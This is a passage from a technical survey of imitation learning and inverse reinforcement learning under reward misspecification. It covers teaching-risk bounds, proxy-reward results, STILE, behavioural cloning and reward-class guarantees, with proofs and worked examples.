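ε_Φ + 2‖e‖∞/(1−γ),

where ε_Φ is the largest difference in any feature total between the best policy and the learner's. The second term is the familiar error term. An optimal expert has no shortfall, so the condition can never hold for one. It is easiest to satisfy for a very poor demonstrator and a short horizon.

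*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to beat demonstrations on every cost feature by a margin, which guarantees an improvement under any nonnegative weights on those features. In a simulated lunar lander, mostly poor demonstrations had an average true return of 113, and the main version of the method reached 268. A version that learned its own features beat demonstrations on all the original cost features 2.24 times as often as a randomly chosen demonstration did, the highest rate of any method on that task, but its average true return was −269. The results come from three training runs and vary widely, but they suggest that a learner can do well on the listed features and badly on the task.

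A compromise is to seek improvement only near the expert's behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study rewards that track the true reward under a base policy but stop tracking it once a learner optimises them. One example is average vehicle speed as a stand-in for short commutes. They penalise the learner for moving its occupancy measure away from the base policy's, and prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a related bound for policies that only do things the base policy sometimes does. They note that for other policies the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad.

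Suppose the car also has a medium speed, for which the feature and the true reward are both 0.75. The expert drives at slow and medium speed equally often, for a value of 6.25. MWAL again drives fast and gets −10. A learner that matches the expert's speed total can drive fast a quarter of the time and slowly otherwise, for a value of only 1.25. The feature and the true reward agree perfectly at the two speeds the expert uses, so Liu and colleagues' bound guarantees that always driving at medium speed, which has a value of 7.5, gains 1.25 over the expert.

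To apply the bound, the designer must assume a correlation between the feature and an unobserved reward, and that assumption is no easier to check than ε_R. The method also needs an expert whose behaviour varies, because if the expert always drives slowly, the only policy left is to drive slowly.

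## A geometric bound for a learner who sees only some of the relevant features

The representation error ε_R gives only the largest size of the missing part of a reward, but a designer may know more about that part. For example, a human driver may judge a trip by features that anyone could list, while the car has only cameras and distance sensors. Haug and colleagues, who devised the five-cell corridor, model this case. Their bound on the loss depends on the angle between the reward and the directions the learner cannot see.

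### Teaching risk

The true reward is R*(s) = w*·φ(s), where φ(s) has k entries and w* has Euclidean length 1. The learner sees Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where A is a matrix with k columns and one row for each visible feature. If A just drops some features, each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A row can also mix features, like a sensor that responds to both speed and road noise. The learner still knows which state it is in and what its actions do, and lacks only some of the features the expert uses to judge states.

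The kernel of A is the set of vectors v with Av = 0. If the feature expectations of two policies differ by a vector in the kernel, every visible feature has the same total under both. The teaching risk is the largest change in value that a unit step in the kernel can produce:

ρ = max of w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖₂ ≤ 1.

The quantity ρ is the length of the projection of w* onto the kernel, and also the cosine of the angle between w* and the kernel. It is 0 if the hidden directions don't affect the reward and 1 if the reward lies entirely in them. When A drops features, ρ is the square root of the dropped features' share of the squared weights. For example, if w* = (0.8, 0.6) and the second feature is hidden, ρ = 0.6. Even if the hidden features have only 1% of the squared weight, ρ = 0.1.

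### The bound and its proof

Suppose the learner matches the features it can see to within ε, so that ‖A(μ_E − μ(π))‖₂ < ε. Theorem 1 of the paper then states that

policy loss < ε/σ(A) + ρ · diam μ(Π).

Here diam μ(Π) is the largest Euclidean distance between the full feature expectations of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest length of Av over unit vectors v perpendicular to the kernel of A. The proof splits the difference in feature expectations into a seen and an unseen part.

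1. Let d = μ_E − μ(π). The policy loss is w*·d.
2. Write d = p + q, where q lies in the kernel of A and p is perpendicular to it.
3. Since Aq = 0, Ap equals Ad and is shorter than ε. By the definition of σ(A), ‖Ap‖₂ ≥ σ(A)‖p‖₂, so ‖p‖₂ < ε/σ(A).
4. w*·p ≤ ‖p‖₂ < ε/σ(A), because w* has length 1.
5. w*·q ≤ ρ‖q‖₂, by the definition of teaching risk.
6. ‖q‖₂ ≤ ‖d‖₂ ≤ diam μ(Π), because q is a perpendicular component of d.

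Adding lines 4 and 5 gives the theorem, which is a version of the earlier bound with a weight term and a residual term. For the weight term, the analyst picks the visible weights that reproduce the seen part of w*, and their length is at most 1/σ(A). The unseen part of w* gives the residual term.

σ(A) matters when the learner sees a feature only faintly. As an invented example, let one sensor report feature 1 and another report 0.995 times feature 1 plus 0.1 times feature 2. The learner can recover both features by subtraction, so ρ = 0. But the two readings are nearly the same, σ(A) is about 0.07, and a tolerance of 0.01 allows a loss of 0.14. An analyst could also treat the faint direction as hidden, which raises σ(A) at the price of a larger ρ.

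The diameter depends on the full features and on how the process moves between states, but not on the reward. Zahavy and colleagues bound it by √k/(1−γ) for features between 0 and 1. If each state has exactly one feature equal to 1 and the rest 0, the bound improves to √2/(1−γ) for any k, because two policies can be no farther apart than if one spent all its time under one feature and the other under a different one. Finding the exact diameter can take a lot of computation, since it means comparing policies whose number grows exponentially with the number of states.

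ρ means little without the diameter. Suppose the reward is the sum of two features, the second hidden, so that ρ = 0.71. If the designer now records the second feature in units a tenth of the size, its values grow tenfold, its weight falls to 0.1, and ρ drops to 0.10. The task is the same, and the learner can lose just as much. The larger diameter makes up for the smaller ρ.

Line 6 can also be very loose. Suppose a process has one indicator feature per state and the learner sees all but one of them. The totals always sum to 1/(1−γ), so the visible totals determine the hidden one, and a learner that matches the visible totals exactly loses nothing. The theorem still allows a loss of ρ times the diameter. Replacing the diameter with the longest difference in the kernel, which is 0 here, corrects this.

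### Against the worst-case error term

With perfect matching, neither of the bounds ρ · diam μ(Π) and 2ε_R/(1−γ) is always smaller. The table gives both for four processes with one indicator feature per state and weights of length 1, along with the largest loss of a learner that matches perfectly. None of these figures is in the paper.

| Process | ρ · diam μ(Π) | 2ε_R/(1−γ) | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
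| Fork with rewards of ±0.71, γ = 0.99 | 140.0 | 141.4 | 140.0 |
| Same choice, but both branches lead to a common end state after one step | 1.4 | 141.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 cells, half worth 0.1 and half −0.1, with free movement, γ = 0.99 | 140.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 |
| Five-cell corridor, γ = 0.9 | 8.30 | 12.65 | 7.85 |

In the first three rows the learner cannot tell the good states from the bad ones, so ρ = 1. In the fork the bound equals the loss, so Theorem 1 cannot be improved in general. In the second row the agent spends only one step in a state with a reward. The diameter reflects this, whereas a bound based on ε_R allows for the error at every step. In the third row the missing reward is spread over 100 features with a weight of 0.1 each. Each single error is small, which keeps ε_R small, but the weight vector still has length 1.

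In the corridor the learner sees only the middle cell, whose weight is 0, so the whole reward is hidden and ρ = 1. Compared with its mirror image, the optimal policy spends 4.11 more units of time in cell 5 and 4.19 more in cell 4, and the same amounts less in cells 1 and 2. The length of that difference is 8.30, which is also the diameter, so the bound is 8.30. The loss is 12.4 with the listed rewards, or 7.85 after dividing them by 1.58, the length of their weight vector. The bound is 6% above this loss. The two would be equal if the differences in time were proportional to the rewards, but the extra time is nearly the same in cells 4 and 5, while the reward in cell 5 is twice as large.

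Both bounds require knowledge of the true reward. For ε_R, the designer needs a limit on the error in every state, but doesn't have to know what causes the error. For ρ, the designer needs the full feature list, the matrix A and the direction of w*. A conference reviewer of the paper by Haug and colleagues asked how anyone could compute ρ in practice, since people use inverse reinforcement learning when they don't know w*. This objection applies to a designer who has only demonstrations, but not to the paper's setting, where a teacher knows both w* and A and can add features for the learner. Without information about w*, the worst possible ρ is 1 if A hides anything, and the bound is then just the diameter. A designer who can argue that the hidden features carry at most 4% of the squared weight can use ρ = 0.2.

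### Whether an optimal expert looks optimal

The earlier result that a missing feature makes an optimal expert look suboptimal is Proposition 1 of Haug and colleagues. Its condition is that ρ > 0. (The zero reward has to be an exception, since every policy is optimal for it.)

An optimal policy's feature expectations lie on the boundary of the set μ(Π), at a point where w* is perpendicular to the boundary. If the boundary is smooth, each point has only one outward perpendicular direction, so any other reward that makes the policy optimal must have a weight vector in the same direction as w*. Every visible reward has a weight vector perpendicular to the kernel of A. When ρ > 0, w* is not perpendicular to the kernel, so no visible reward's weight vector has the same direction as w*.

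Theorem 2 limits how suboptimal the expert can look. For some visible weights of length 1, a truly optimal expert falls short of the best policy by at most

diam μ(Π) · ‖A‖ · ρ / √(1 − ρ²),

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. The proof starts from the expert's optimality. No policy beats the expert on the whole reward, so any policy that beats the expert on the seen part must lose at least as much on the unseen part, and that loss is at most ρ · diam μ(Π). The remaining factors rescale the visible weights to length 1.

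Read in reverse, Theorem 2 is a test for a missing feature. If an optimal expert falls short by at least g under every visible weight vector of length 1, then

ρ ≥ g / √(g² + (‖A‖ · diam μ(Π))²).

In the corridor, the visible reward that best fits the optimal expert is a penalty on the middle cell. The expert spends 0.54 units of time there and could spend as little as 0.20, so g = 0.34 and the test gives ρ ≥ 0.04. This bound is valid but weak, since the true value of ρ is 1.

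### Corners

A finite decision process has no such smooth boundary, because μ(Π) is a polytope. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves that the set of all occupancy measures is the convex hull of finitely many points, one for each deterministic policy. Feature expectations are a linear function of occupancy measures, so μ(Π) is also the convex hull of finitely many points. The proposition also assumes that μ(Π) is the closure of an open set. This is false with one indicator feature per state, because the feature expectations always sum to the same number, which makes the polytope flat in at least one direction.

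*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* describes the rewards that make an expert optimal as the normal cone at the expert's occupancy measure. This cone is a single ray where the boundary is smooth, but at a corner it is wide and may contain visible rewards as well as the true one. Karwowski and colleagues illustrate the same geometry with two states and two actions. As they turn a stand-in reward away from the true one, the optimised policy stays at one corner until the angle passes a threshold, then jumps to another.

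The corridor provides a counterexample to the proposition's conclusion. If the learner sees only cell 5 instead of only cell 3, the hidden weights make up 60% of the squared total, so ρ = 0.77. The optimal policy is also the only one that maximizes time in cell 5, so it is optimal for a visible reward despite the large teaching risk.

The missing warning does no harm here, as with the driver who stays in the right lane. A learner that matches exactly loses nothing, though the bound in Theorem 1 is 6.43. If the learner's time in cell 5 is off by ε, its loss is at most about 2.1ε by the formula for the exact worst-case loss.

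Theorem 2 doesn't have this problem, because its proof uses only the expert's optimality, not the shape of the boundary. But it is only an upper bound on how bad the expert can look, and a corner in the boundary can make the expert look perfect at any ρ below 1.

### A poor fit has several explanations

An expert may look suboptimal because a feature is missing or because the expert really is suboptimal. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a medical example. Doctors prescribe treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, a standard analysis may conclude that B is better and that the doctors get a quarter of the cases wrong. But the doctors may equally well have been right every time. The records are the same in both cases,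 so the analyst's choice of explanation depends on whether they trust the doctors or the record-keeping more.

A learner that matches the doctors' treatment rates without seeing blood pressure prescribes A to a random quarter of the patients. With invented scores of 1 for the right treatment and 0 for the wrong one, the doctors average 1 per patient and the learner averages 0.625, which is less than the 0.75 from always prescribing B. This learner is at a greater disadvantage than the one in Haug and colleagues' model, because blood pressure is missing from its view of the state as well as from its reward.

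Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are near-optimal and search for the smallest hidden adjustment to the reward, one per patient, that makes the recorded actions look optimal. The result estimates how much information must be missing if the doctors are near-optimal. It cannot test that assumption, since a large enough adjustment could encode a patient's whole sequence of treatments and make any behaviour look optimal. The size of the hidden factor also depends on its units. In a linear model it can be as small as one likes if its weight is large enough, so they fix the form in which it enters the reward.

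Confidence estimates are ambiguous in the same way. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had a robot arm estimate both the weights and a number β, which measures how closely the human's behaviour follows the best available weights. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. A computed demonstration that kept a cup close to the table gave the highest β. A real person's demonstration of the same task was noisier and gave a lower β, though the robot still identified the right weights. When the demonstration instead kept the cup away from the person's body, and distance from the body was not one of the features, β was lowest and the robot spread its belief over all the weights.

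Here the missing feature produced a clearly worse fit than human noise did. That is encouraging, but the comparison uses three demonstrations, and the one with the missing feature was free of noise. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may fit behaviour that depends on a missing feature fairly well with the features it has, and attribute the rest to slight noise. They expect this to happen more often as the class of rewards grows, and think only much more human input can resolve it.

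Inattention can also make demonstrations misleading. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), demonstrators care about a feature but pay it too little attention, so their behaviour contains little information about its weight. The robot's remedy is to ask for further demonstrations aimed at the neglected features, which works only for features already on its list.

A designer who knows how good the expert is can narrow these possibilities. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) grades each candidate reward by the expert's shortfall from the best policy under it, which is the quantity Theorem 2 bounds. For an imperfect expert, it accepts any reward under which the shortfall falls in a range known in advance. The designer can then suspect a missing feature when no visible reward is acceptable. In the corridor, this requires considerable trust that the expert is close to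 optimal. A designer who allows a shortfall of 0.34 (about 3% of the total discounted time of 10) will accept that the expert dislikes the middle cell and is slightly careless about avoiding it.

### A perfect fit certifies nothing

Relying on a good fit is no safer. In the fork, every visible reward is constant, so any behaviour looks optimal. Excluding constant rewards does not solve the problem, as a change to the corridor shows.

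If the middle cell is worth 2 instead of 0 and the other rewards stay the same, the optimal policy goes to the middle and then alternates between cells 3 and 4. An expert following this policy looks perfect to a learner that sees only the middle cell, because no policy can spend more time there. The learner can match that time by alternating between cells 2 and 3, but its value is then 7.2, compared with the expert's 11.4.

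The expert looks optimal both to the learner that sees only cell 5 and to the learner that sees only this more valuable middle cell, but the first loses nothing and the second can lose 4.2. Only the first meets the uniqueness condition from the discussion of harmless missing features, because a single policy achieves the best total for cell 5, while several do for the middle cell.

### Measured loss and teaching risk

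Haug and colleagues tested how performance varies with ρ in 20-by-20 gridworlds. They grouped the cells into 100 2-by-2 blocks, with one indicator feature per block and random true weights. For each number of visible features from 1 to 100, they drew five random matrices A, giving 500 learners for each discount factor. Each learner used Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm to match an optimal policy as seen through its own matrix. They measured relative performance, which is 1 for the best policy and 0 for the worst.

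Haug and colleagues tried three discount factors, and for each one, performance varied less as the teaching risk ρ fell. Learners with a low risk did consistently well. Results were mixed at high risk, but many learners still did well, so Haug and colleagues call the bound overly conservative in general. They show the results as scatter plots, without a fitted curve or a correlation.

The bound was probably so loose because the diameter is much larger than the gap between the best and worst policies. A random unit vector with 100 entries typically has entries ranging from about −0.25 to 0.25, so in a rough calculation that ignores travel time, the best and worst policies differ by about 0.5 per unit of discounted time. The diameter is about 1.41 per unit, so the bound exceeds the whole gap unless ρ is below about 0.35. For random matrices, ρ² averages 1 minus the visible share of the features,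 so a typical learner must see 88 of the 100 features before the theorem rules out even the worst policy.

The experiment also measures typical losses, not the loss of the worst learner that the theorem covers. The projection algorithm returns one of many matching policies, and with random weights there is no reason to expect a particularly bad one. Random mixtures of all 100 features are also an unusual way to hide information, since a designer is more likely to leave out one specific thing.

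Learners with a high teaching risk did better when γ was larger. Haug and colleagues explain that with heavy discounting a learner must find high rewards quickly, so it has to know where they are, whereas with little discounting it only needs to know of one good place, however distant. Performance here is relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. That gap grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ), so with a larger γ a learner can lose a smaller share of the gap and still lose more reward in total.

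## Guarantees that do not assume the reward is in the class

Every error term so far, from ε_R to the one based on teaching risk, depends on a part of the reward that the designer left out and therefore cannot measure. Some guarantees avoid this because they hold for every bounded reward. They require the learner to copy much more of the expert's behaviour than a few feature totals, which takes more demonstrations and usually a learner that can behave as the expert does.

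### Two kinds of misspecification

A reward-agnostic guarantee bounds the policy loss for every bounded reward function. A policy-agnostic guarantee holds even if the expert's policy is not among those the learner can play. Researchers use "misspecified" both when the true reward is outside the assumed class and when the expert's policy is outside the learner's, so a guarantee "under misspecification" may not hold when a feature is missing.

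Abbeel and Ng's learner can play any policy in a finite decision process, so it can always copy the expert, and only the reward can fall outside the class. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study learners that cannot fully copy the expert. For example, a self-driving car may not recognise hand gestures that a human driver understands, and a humanoid robot does not have the body of the person it imitates. Such a learner makes mistakes however many demonstrations it sees. But their results on inverse reinforcement learning assume that the true reward belongs to a known class. Swamy and colleagues, who proved that a small mismatch per step can lead to a loss proportional to the length of the task, assume both that the class contains the reward and that the learner can play the expert's policy.

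Most of these papers count a fixed number H of steps instead of discounting. H then plays the role of 1/(1−γ).

### A longer list of tests

The designer could keep the matching approach and simply match more things. Let F be any set of functions of state and action, which serve as tests. The derivation of 2ε_R/(1−γ) still works if the closest test in F replaces the closest weighted sum of features, and it gives

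policy loss ≤ max over f in F of Σ (d_E − d_π) f + 2/(1−γ) · min over f in F of ‖R* − f‖∞.

The first term is the learner's mismatch on the tests, and the second is the reward's distance from them. Enlarging F cannot increase that distance, but it gives the learner more to match and estimate.

Swamy and colleagues call the expected values of such tests moments, and compare three kinds. Reward moments are total rewards under possible reward functions, and matching them requires running the learner's policy in the environment or a simulator. The other two kinds are based on action values. Off-policy moments compare the learner's actions with the expert's in the states that the expert visited, so recorded demonstrations are enough. On-policy moments compare them in the states that the learner visits, so the expert must be available to say what they would do there. With an average mismatch of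 ε per step, the loss is at most of order εH for reward moments and εH² for off-policy moments. For on-policy moments it is at most of order εH times a "recoverability" constant, which measures how much reward a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards.

Choosing among these three doesn't help with a missing feature. Action values are totals of future rewards, so they omit whatever the class of rewards omits. In all three cases, the omitted part adds to the learner's loss the difference between the expert's and the learner's residual totals, which can be as large as 2‖e‖∞H.

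Adding features requires few extra trajectories as long as the true reward has small weights on them, but large weights can raise the number needed. The number of trajectories that Syed and Schapire's guarantee requires grows with ln(2k/δ), so going from 100 features to 10,000 increases it by only 56% for δ = 0.05.

### One feature for every state and action

If the features are indicators, one for each state-action pair, every reward is in their span and the weights are the rewards themselves. If all rewards are 1 or −1, the absolute weights sum to the number of pairs, whereas Abbeel and Ng allow a sum of at most 1. A reward that is nonzero in a single pair still meets their limit, but a designer who wants a guarantee for every reward has to allow for a sum as large as the number of pairs.

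Abbeel and Ng's gridworld has 65,536 state-action pairs, so the weight vector can have a Euclidean length of 256. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the learner must match the indicators to within 1/256. Their theorem then requires about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ trajectories, compared with ten million for 64 features. The larger figure is far too pessimistic because the formula treats every indicator as if it could be on all the time, although only one can be on at once.

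*Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) gives a much better bound. A learner that matches the observed frequencies of states and actions as closely as possible has an expected loss of at most order H√(|S|/m), where H is the horizon, |S| is the number of states and m is the number of trajectories. The number of trajectories needed to guarantee a given loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of states. Matching a short list of features avoids this growth.

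An intermediate choice is to use one indicator for each block of neighbouring cells. Suppose that the reward in this gridworld depends only on the cell, lies between −1 and 1, and changes by at most 0.005 between adjacent cells. The best value for a block is halfway between its highest and lowest rewards. For γ = 0.99, the table gives the remaining error term and the number of trajectories that is enough to keep the expected loss from sampling to at most 1. The trajectory counts use the bound 2√(k/m)/(1−γ), which follows from a standard estimate of how much observed frequencies differ from true ones.

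| Size of block | Indicators | Error term from the reward | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 | 64 | 15 | 2.6 million |
| 8 by 8 | 256 | 7 | 10 million |
| 4 by 4 | 1,024 | 3 | 41 million |
| 2 by 2 | 4,096 | 1 | 164 million |
| Single cells | 16,384 | 0 | 655 million |

The last row needs no assumption about how the reward varies. In the other rows, the designer has replaced the assumption that the reward is linear with the assumption that it is smooth. Smoothness may be easier to defend, but a single dangerous cell in the middle of a safe block would violate it.

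### Copying the noise in the demonstrations

Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that matching observed frequencies can lose on the order of H/√m, even with two states and two actions. In their example, the expert's first action leads to either state with equal probability, and the agent stays there for the rest of the task. Only one state has a reward, and the learner can make the other more likely by choosing a different first action.

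Suppose that H = 100 and that 55 of 100 demonstrations end in the unrewarded state. The learner cannot detect that this was chance, so it matches the record by sometimes taking the other action, which the expert never took, and ends up in the unrewarded state 55% of the time. It loses about 5 of the expert's reward of 50. A learner that copied the expert's recorded actions would have lost nothing.

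The reward in this example can be one of the tests, so adding features would not help. The paper instead proposes replay estimation, in which the learner copies the expert's actions in a simulator wherever the demonstrations show what the expert does, then uses the resulting trajectories to estimate the frequencies with less noise. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of states, this reduces the loss to the smaller of H^(3/2)/m and H/√m.

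### A tournament between policies

All of these methods assume that the learner can play the expert's policy. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues drop this assumption and make none about the reward. Their method, STILE (Scheffé Tournament Imitation Learning), chooses a policy from a finite set Π.

1. For each pair of policies in Π, find the function, with values between −1 and 1, that best tells them apart. It is 1 where the first policy spends more time and −1 where the second does.
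2. Compute the average of every such function over the expert's recorded states and actions.
3. Score each policy by its largest disagreement with these averages, over all the functions on the list.
4. Choose the policy with the smallest score.

The method needs to know how much time each policy spends in each state, and hence the transition probabilities. If d̄ is the occupancy measure rescaled to sum to 1, the chosen policy satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

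policy loss ≤ 3/(1−γ) · min over π in Π of ‖d̄_π − d̄_E‖₁ + Õ( 1/(1−γ) · √( (ln|Π| + ln(1/δ)) / m ) ).

Here m counts recorded state-action pairs rather than trajectories, and Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The proof's only assumption about the reward is that its absolute value is at most 1, so the bound is reward-agnostic and policy-agnostic.

The factor of 3 comes from comparing the chosen policy with the best policy in Π. Let D be the best policy's distance from the expert. With unlimited data, the best policy's score is at most D, so the chosen policy's is too. The function that distinguishes the two policies is on the list, and both are within D of the expert on it, so they are within 2D of each other. Since the best policy is at distance D from the expert, the chosen policy is within 3D of the expert.

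STILE needs less data because its list of functions is short. If the learner compared each policy with the demonstrations on all bounded functions, it would have to estimate the time spent in every state. STILE has to estimate at most |Π|² averages, and the amount of data it needs grows with the logarithm of that number. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof give 2.7 million recorded pairs for 1,000 policies and a sampling error of 1, and 4.9 million for a million policies. The computation grows much faster, since a million policies form about 500 billion pairs of policies. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues present STILE as a statistical result and say that it is impractical for neural networks.

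STILE succeeds in the fork, unlike a constant feature. The function that separates the two policies is 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, and the expert's trajectories show which branch to take. The designer doesn't have to know that the states differ in reward.

However, the bound easily becomes useless. If the best available policy spends a third of its time differently from the expert, D is 2/3 and the first term reaches 2/(1−γ), the largest loss possible. Suppose a delivery robot is too wide for the corridor that the expert uses, and takes another corridor of the same length. It spends most of its time in different states, so the designer learns almost nothing from the bound, even if nobody cares which corridor the robot uses. Matching the features "parcel delivered" and "time taken" would guarantee a loss close to zero. The bound is much looser because it has to hold for every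 reward, including those that depend on the corridor, while a feature list specifies which differences matter.

### What the practical algorithm assumes

For larger problems, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose GUITAR, which alternates between updating a reward and improving a policy. To save exploration, it starts the learner in states from the demonstrations instead of at the beginning of the task. With unlimited demonstrations, its loss is at most

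H·ε_Π + H²·ε_opt + H·√(ln|𝓡|/n),

where ε_opt is the error in policy optimisation, n the number of rounds and 𝓡 the class of rewards. The policy completeness error ε_Π measures how far the learner's possible improvements, in the states that the expert visits, fall short of those available with unrestricted actions. It covers the worst policy in Π and the worst reward in 𝓡. It can be small even if the learner cannot copy the expert exactly, because a different action may be nearly as good.

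This guarantee is policy-agnostic, but it assumes that the true reward is in 𝓡, because the first step of the proof replaces the true reward with the worst reward in 𝓡. If the true reward is outside 𝓡, the same argument as before adds 2H times its distance from 𝓡 to the bound. GUITAR can therefore handle a robot whose joints differ from the expert's, but it has no special protection against a feature that the designer forgot.

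An efficient algorithm needs some structural assumption, such as a small ε_Π. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound by Jia and colleagues (2024) for problems in which the expert's policy is outside Π. In some of these problems, a learner needs a number of queries proportional to the number of policies, which can be as large as 2^H, to get within 1/4 of optimal. This holds even if the learner observes the true reward and can ask for the expert's action values, so the difficulty here comes from restricting the policies to Π.

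### Copying actions

The oldest reward-agnostic method is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as supervised learning. Without using features or rewards, the learner trains a classifier to predict the expert's action in each state and then takes the predicted action.

Suppose the expert is deterministic, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the classifier picks the wrong action with probability p at each step. In the worst case the learner never recovers from its first mistake. A first mistake at step t has probability p(1−p)^(t−1) and costs at most H − t + 1. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use this argument to explain a known bound:

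policy loss ≤ min(H, pH²), up to a constant.

With H = 100 and p = 0.001, pH² is 10, and summing the individual terms gives about 4.9. With p = 0.01, pH² is 100, which is the largest loss possible, while a feature-matching learner loses at most 2 when ε_R is 0.01. A policy class that forces the learner to make mistakes 1% of the time can therefore cause a much larger loss than a reward class that is wrong by 1% everywhere. The second factor of H arises because one wrong action can change all later states, whereas one wrong reward affects only a single step.

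Syed uses the same approach in his thesis. He drops the assumption of a linear reward, reduces apprenticeship learning to classification, and proves one guarantee for any expert and another for a good one. For discounted rewards between 0 and 1, a bound of this type follows from two observations. If the classifier is wrong for a share p of the expert's discounted time, the mistakes take up p/(1−γ) units of time. Each can cost at most 1/(1−γ) in future reward, so the loss is at most p/(1−γ)². (This is a standard calculation, not a formula from the thesis.)

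How small p can be depends on the data. Rajaraman and colleagues show that in a finite process, with m trajectories from a deterministic expert, behavioural cloning has an expected loss of at most order |S|H²/m. For an expert who randomises, the bound grows only by a factor of log m. They also prove that a learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities cannot improve on |S|H²/m in general, even if it can ask the expert for advice during the task. In a state the expert never visited in the demonstrations, the learner doesn't know what the expert would do or where its own actions lead.

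Ignoring constants, the upper bounds guarantee an expected loss of at most x with about |S|H²/x trajectories for cloning and |S|H²/x² for frequency matching. By these bounds, matching needs a tenth as many trajectories as cloning when x is 10, but ten times as many when x is 0.1. MIMIC-MD, an algorithm by Rajaraman and colleagues for known transitions, combines the two methods by copying the expert in states that the demonstrations cover and matching frequencies elsewhere. Its expected loss is at most of order the smaller of |S|H^(3/2)/m and H√(|S|/m).

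The second factor of H also comes partly from counting mistakes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra for classifiers trained by maximum likelihood, which choose the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. If the policy class contains the expert and is small enough to learn, the loss depends on the largest possible total reward and on how much the expert randomises, with no further dependence on the horizon. This bound is more useful for the delivery robot that receives a single reward of 1, for which the term 2ε_R/(1−γ) was larger than anything it could lose. The result is consistent with the H² in finite processes, where one factor of H is the largest total reward and the other reflects the size of a policy class in which the expert may follow a different rule at each step.

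If the learner can follow the expert's policy, none of these bounds has a term like 2ε_R/(1−γ) that remains with unlimited data. But "every reward" means every reward that depends on the *recorded* states and actions. In the example of the doctors whose records omit blood pressure, a cloning learner learns the same poor policy as one that matches treatment rates. STILE would also choose that policy if it were available, because the functions in its tournament cannot depend on blood pressure either.

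### A class of rewards or a class of policies

Behavioural cloning replaces an assumption about the reward with one about the expert's policy. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, argue that this is often a poor choice. They study single-step tasks, in which the learner sees a question and gives an answer. A mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in wording. A learner that models the expert's policy has to model which of these the expert would write, even though any of them would do. It may be easier to describe what makes a solution correct.

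They therefore assume that the true reward belongs to a known finite class 𝓡, and allow any expert at all. Their learner's loss is at most of order

√(Δ · ln|𝓡| / m) + ln|𝓡| / m,

where Δ is the expert's own shortfall from the best policy. For an optimal expert the first part vanishes. With a million candidate rewards and 1,000 demonstrations, the second part is about 0.014. Syed and Schapire's approach, adapted to this setting, has a bound of √(ln|𝓡|/m), or about 0.12. (Both figures leave out constants.) Neither bound depends on the number of possible answers.

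For optimal experts, Joshi and colleagues show that a small reward class is a strictly weaker assumption than a small policy class. Given a class of policies, they construct an artificial reward for each one, which is 1 for any answer the policy might give and 0 for all others. This artificial reward class has no more members than the policy class. If a learner loses at most ε under the artificial reward for the expert's policy, at most a fraction ε of its answers are ones the expert would never give. The rest are answers the expert might give, which are all optimal, so the learner also loses at most ε under the true reward.

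The reverse construction doesn't work because a single reward can have a huge number of optimal policies. If ten questions have three correct answers each, an optimal policy can choose uniformly from any nonempty subset of the correct answers to each question. That gives 7 options per question and 7¹⁰ ≈ 282 million policies, even though there is nothing to learn when only one reward is possible.

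Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood may fail to learn in this setting, even in simple situations. An invented example with two candidate rewards shows one way this can happen. Under the true reward, only the right answers count as correct, while under the other, every answer does. A policy that repeats the recorded answer to each recorded question and writes nonsense in reply to any other question gives the recorded answers the highest possible likelihood. This policy is also optimal under the second reward, so maximum likelihood over all policies that are optimal for some candidate may return it. A learner that looks for answers that are good under both rewards gets every question right without any demonstrations.

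The comparison depends on the expert being optimal. If the expert sometimes makes mistakes, those mistakes also count as correct under the artificial reward. Cloning then still has a guarantee for every reward if the policy class is right, and the reward-class method still has one for every expert if the reward class is right, but neither assumption implies the other.

Joshi and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the true reward is in a class 𝓡. Their learner never observes the reward, so the bound holds for whichever reward in 𝓡 is true. If the true reward is at a distance η from the nearest member of 𝓡, the learner can lose another 2η, by the usual argument applied to a single step. An optimal expert may also fall short by up to 2η under that nearest reward, which brings back some of the slower √(1/m) term. A richer class such as a neural network reduces η, but a network with a million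 32-bit parameters has a ln|𝓡| of up to 22 million, and the bound then requires more demonstrations than anyone is likely to collect.

### Linear rewards without a true reward

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour keep the linear rewards and prove a guarantee that does not involve the true reward. Their learner's policies are "soft-optimal", which means they maximise the reward plus a bonus for randomness. The theorem bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole trajectories. This divergence measures how poorly one probability distribution predicts samples from another. Up to a constant factor, it is at most the smallest divergence that any linear reward in the class achieves, plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

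If no linear reward reproduces the expert's behaviour, the first part does not go away with more data. The theorem doesn't bound policy loss, but a standard inequality (Pinsker's) turns it into a bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the divergence is D, then

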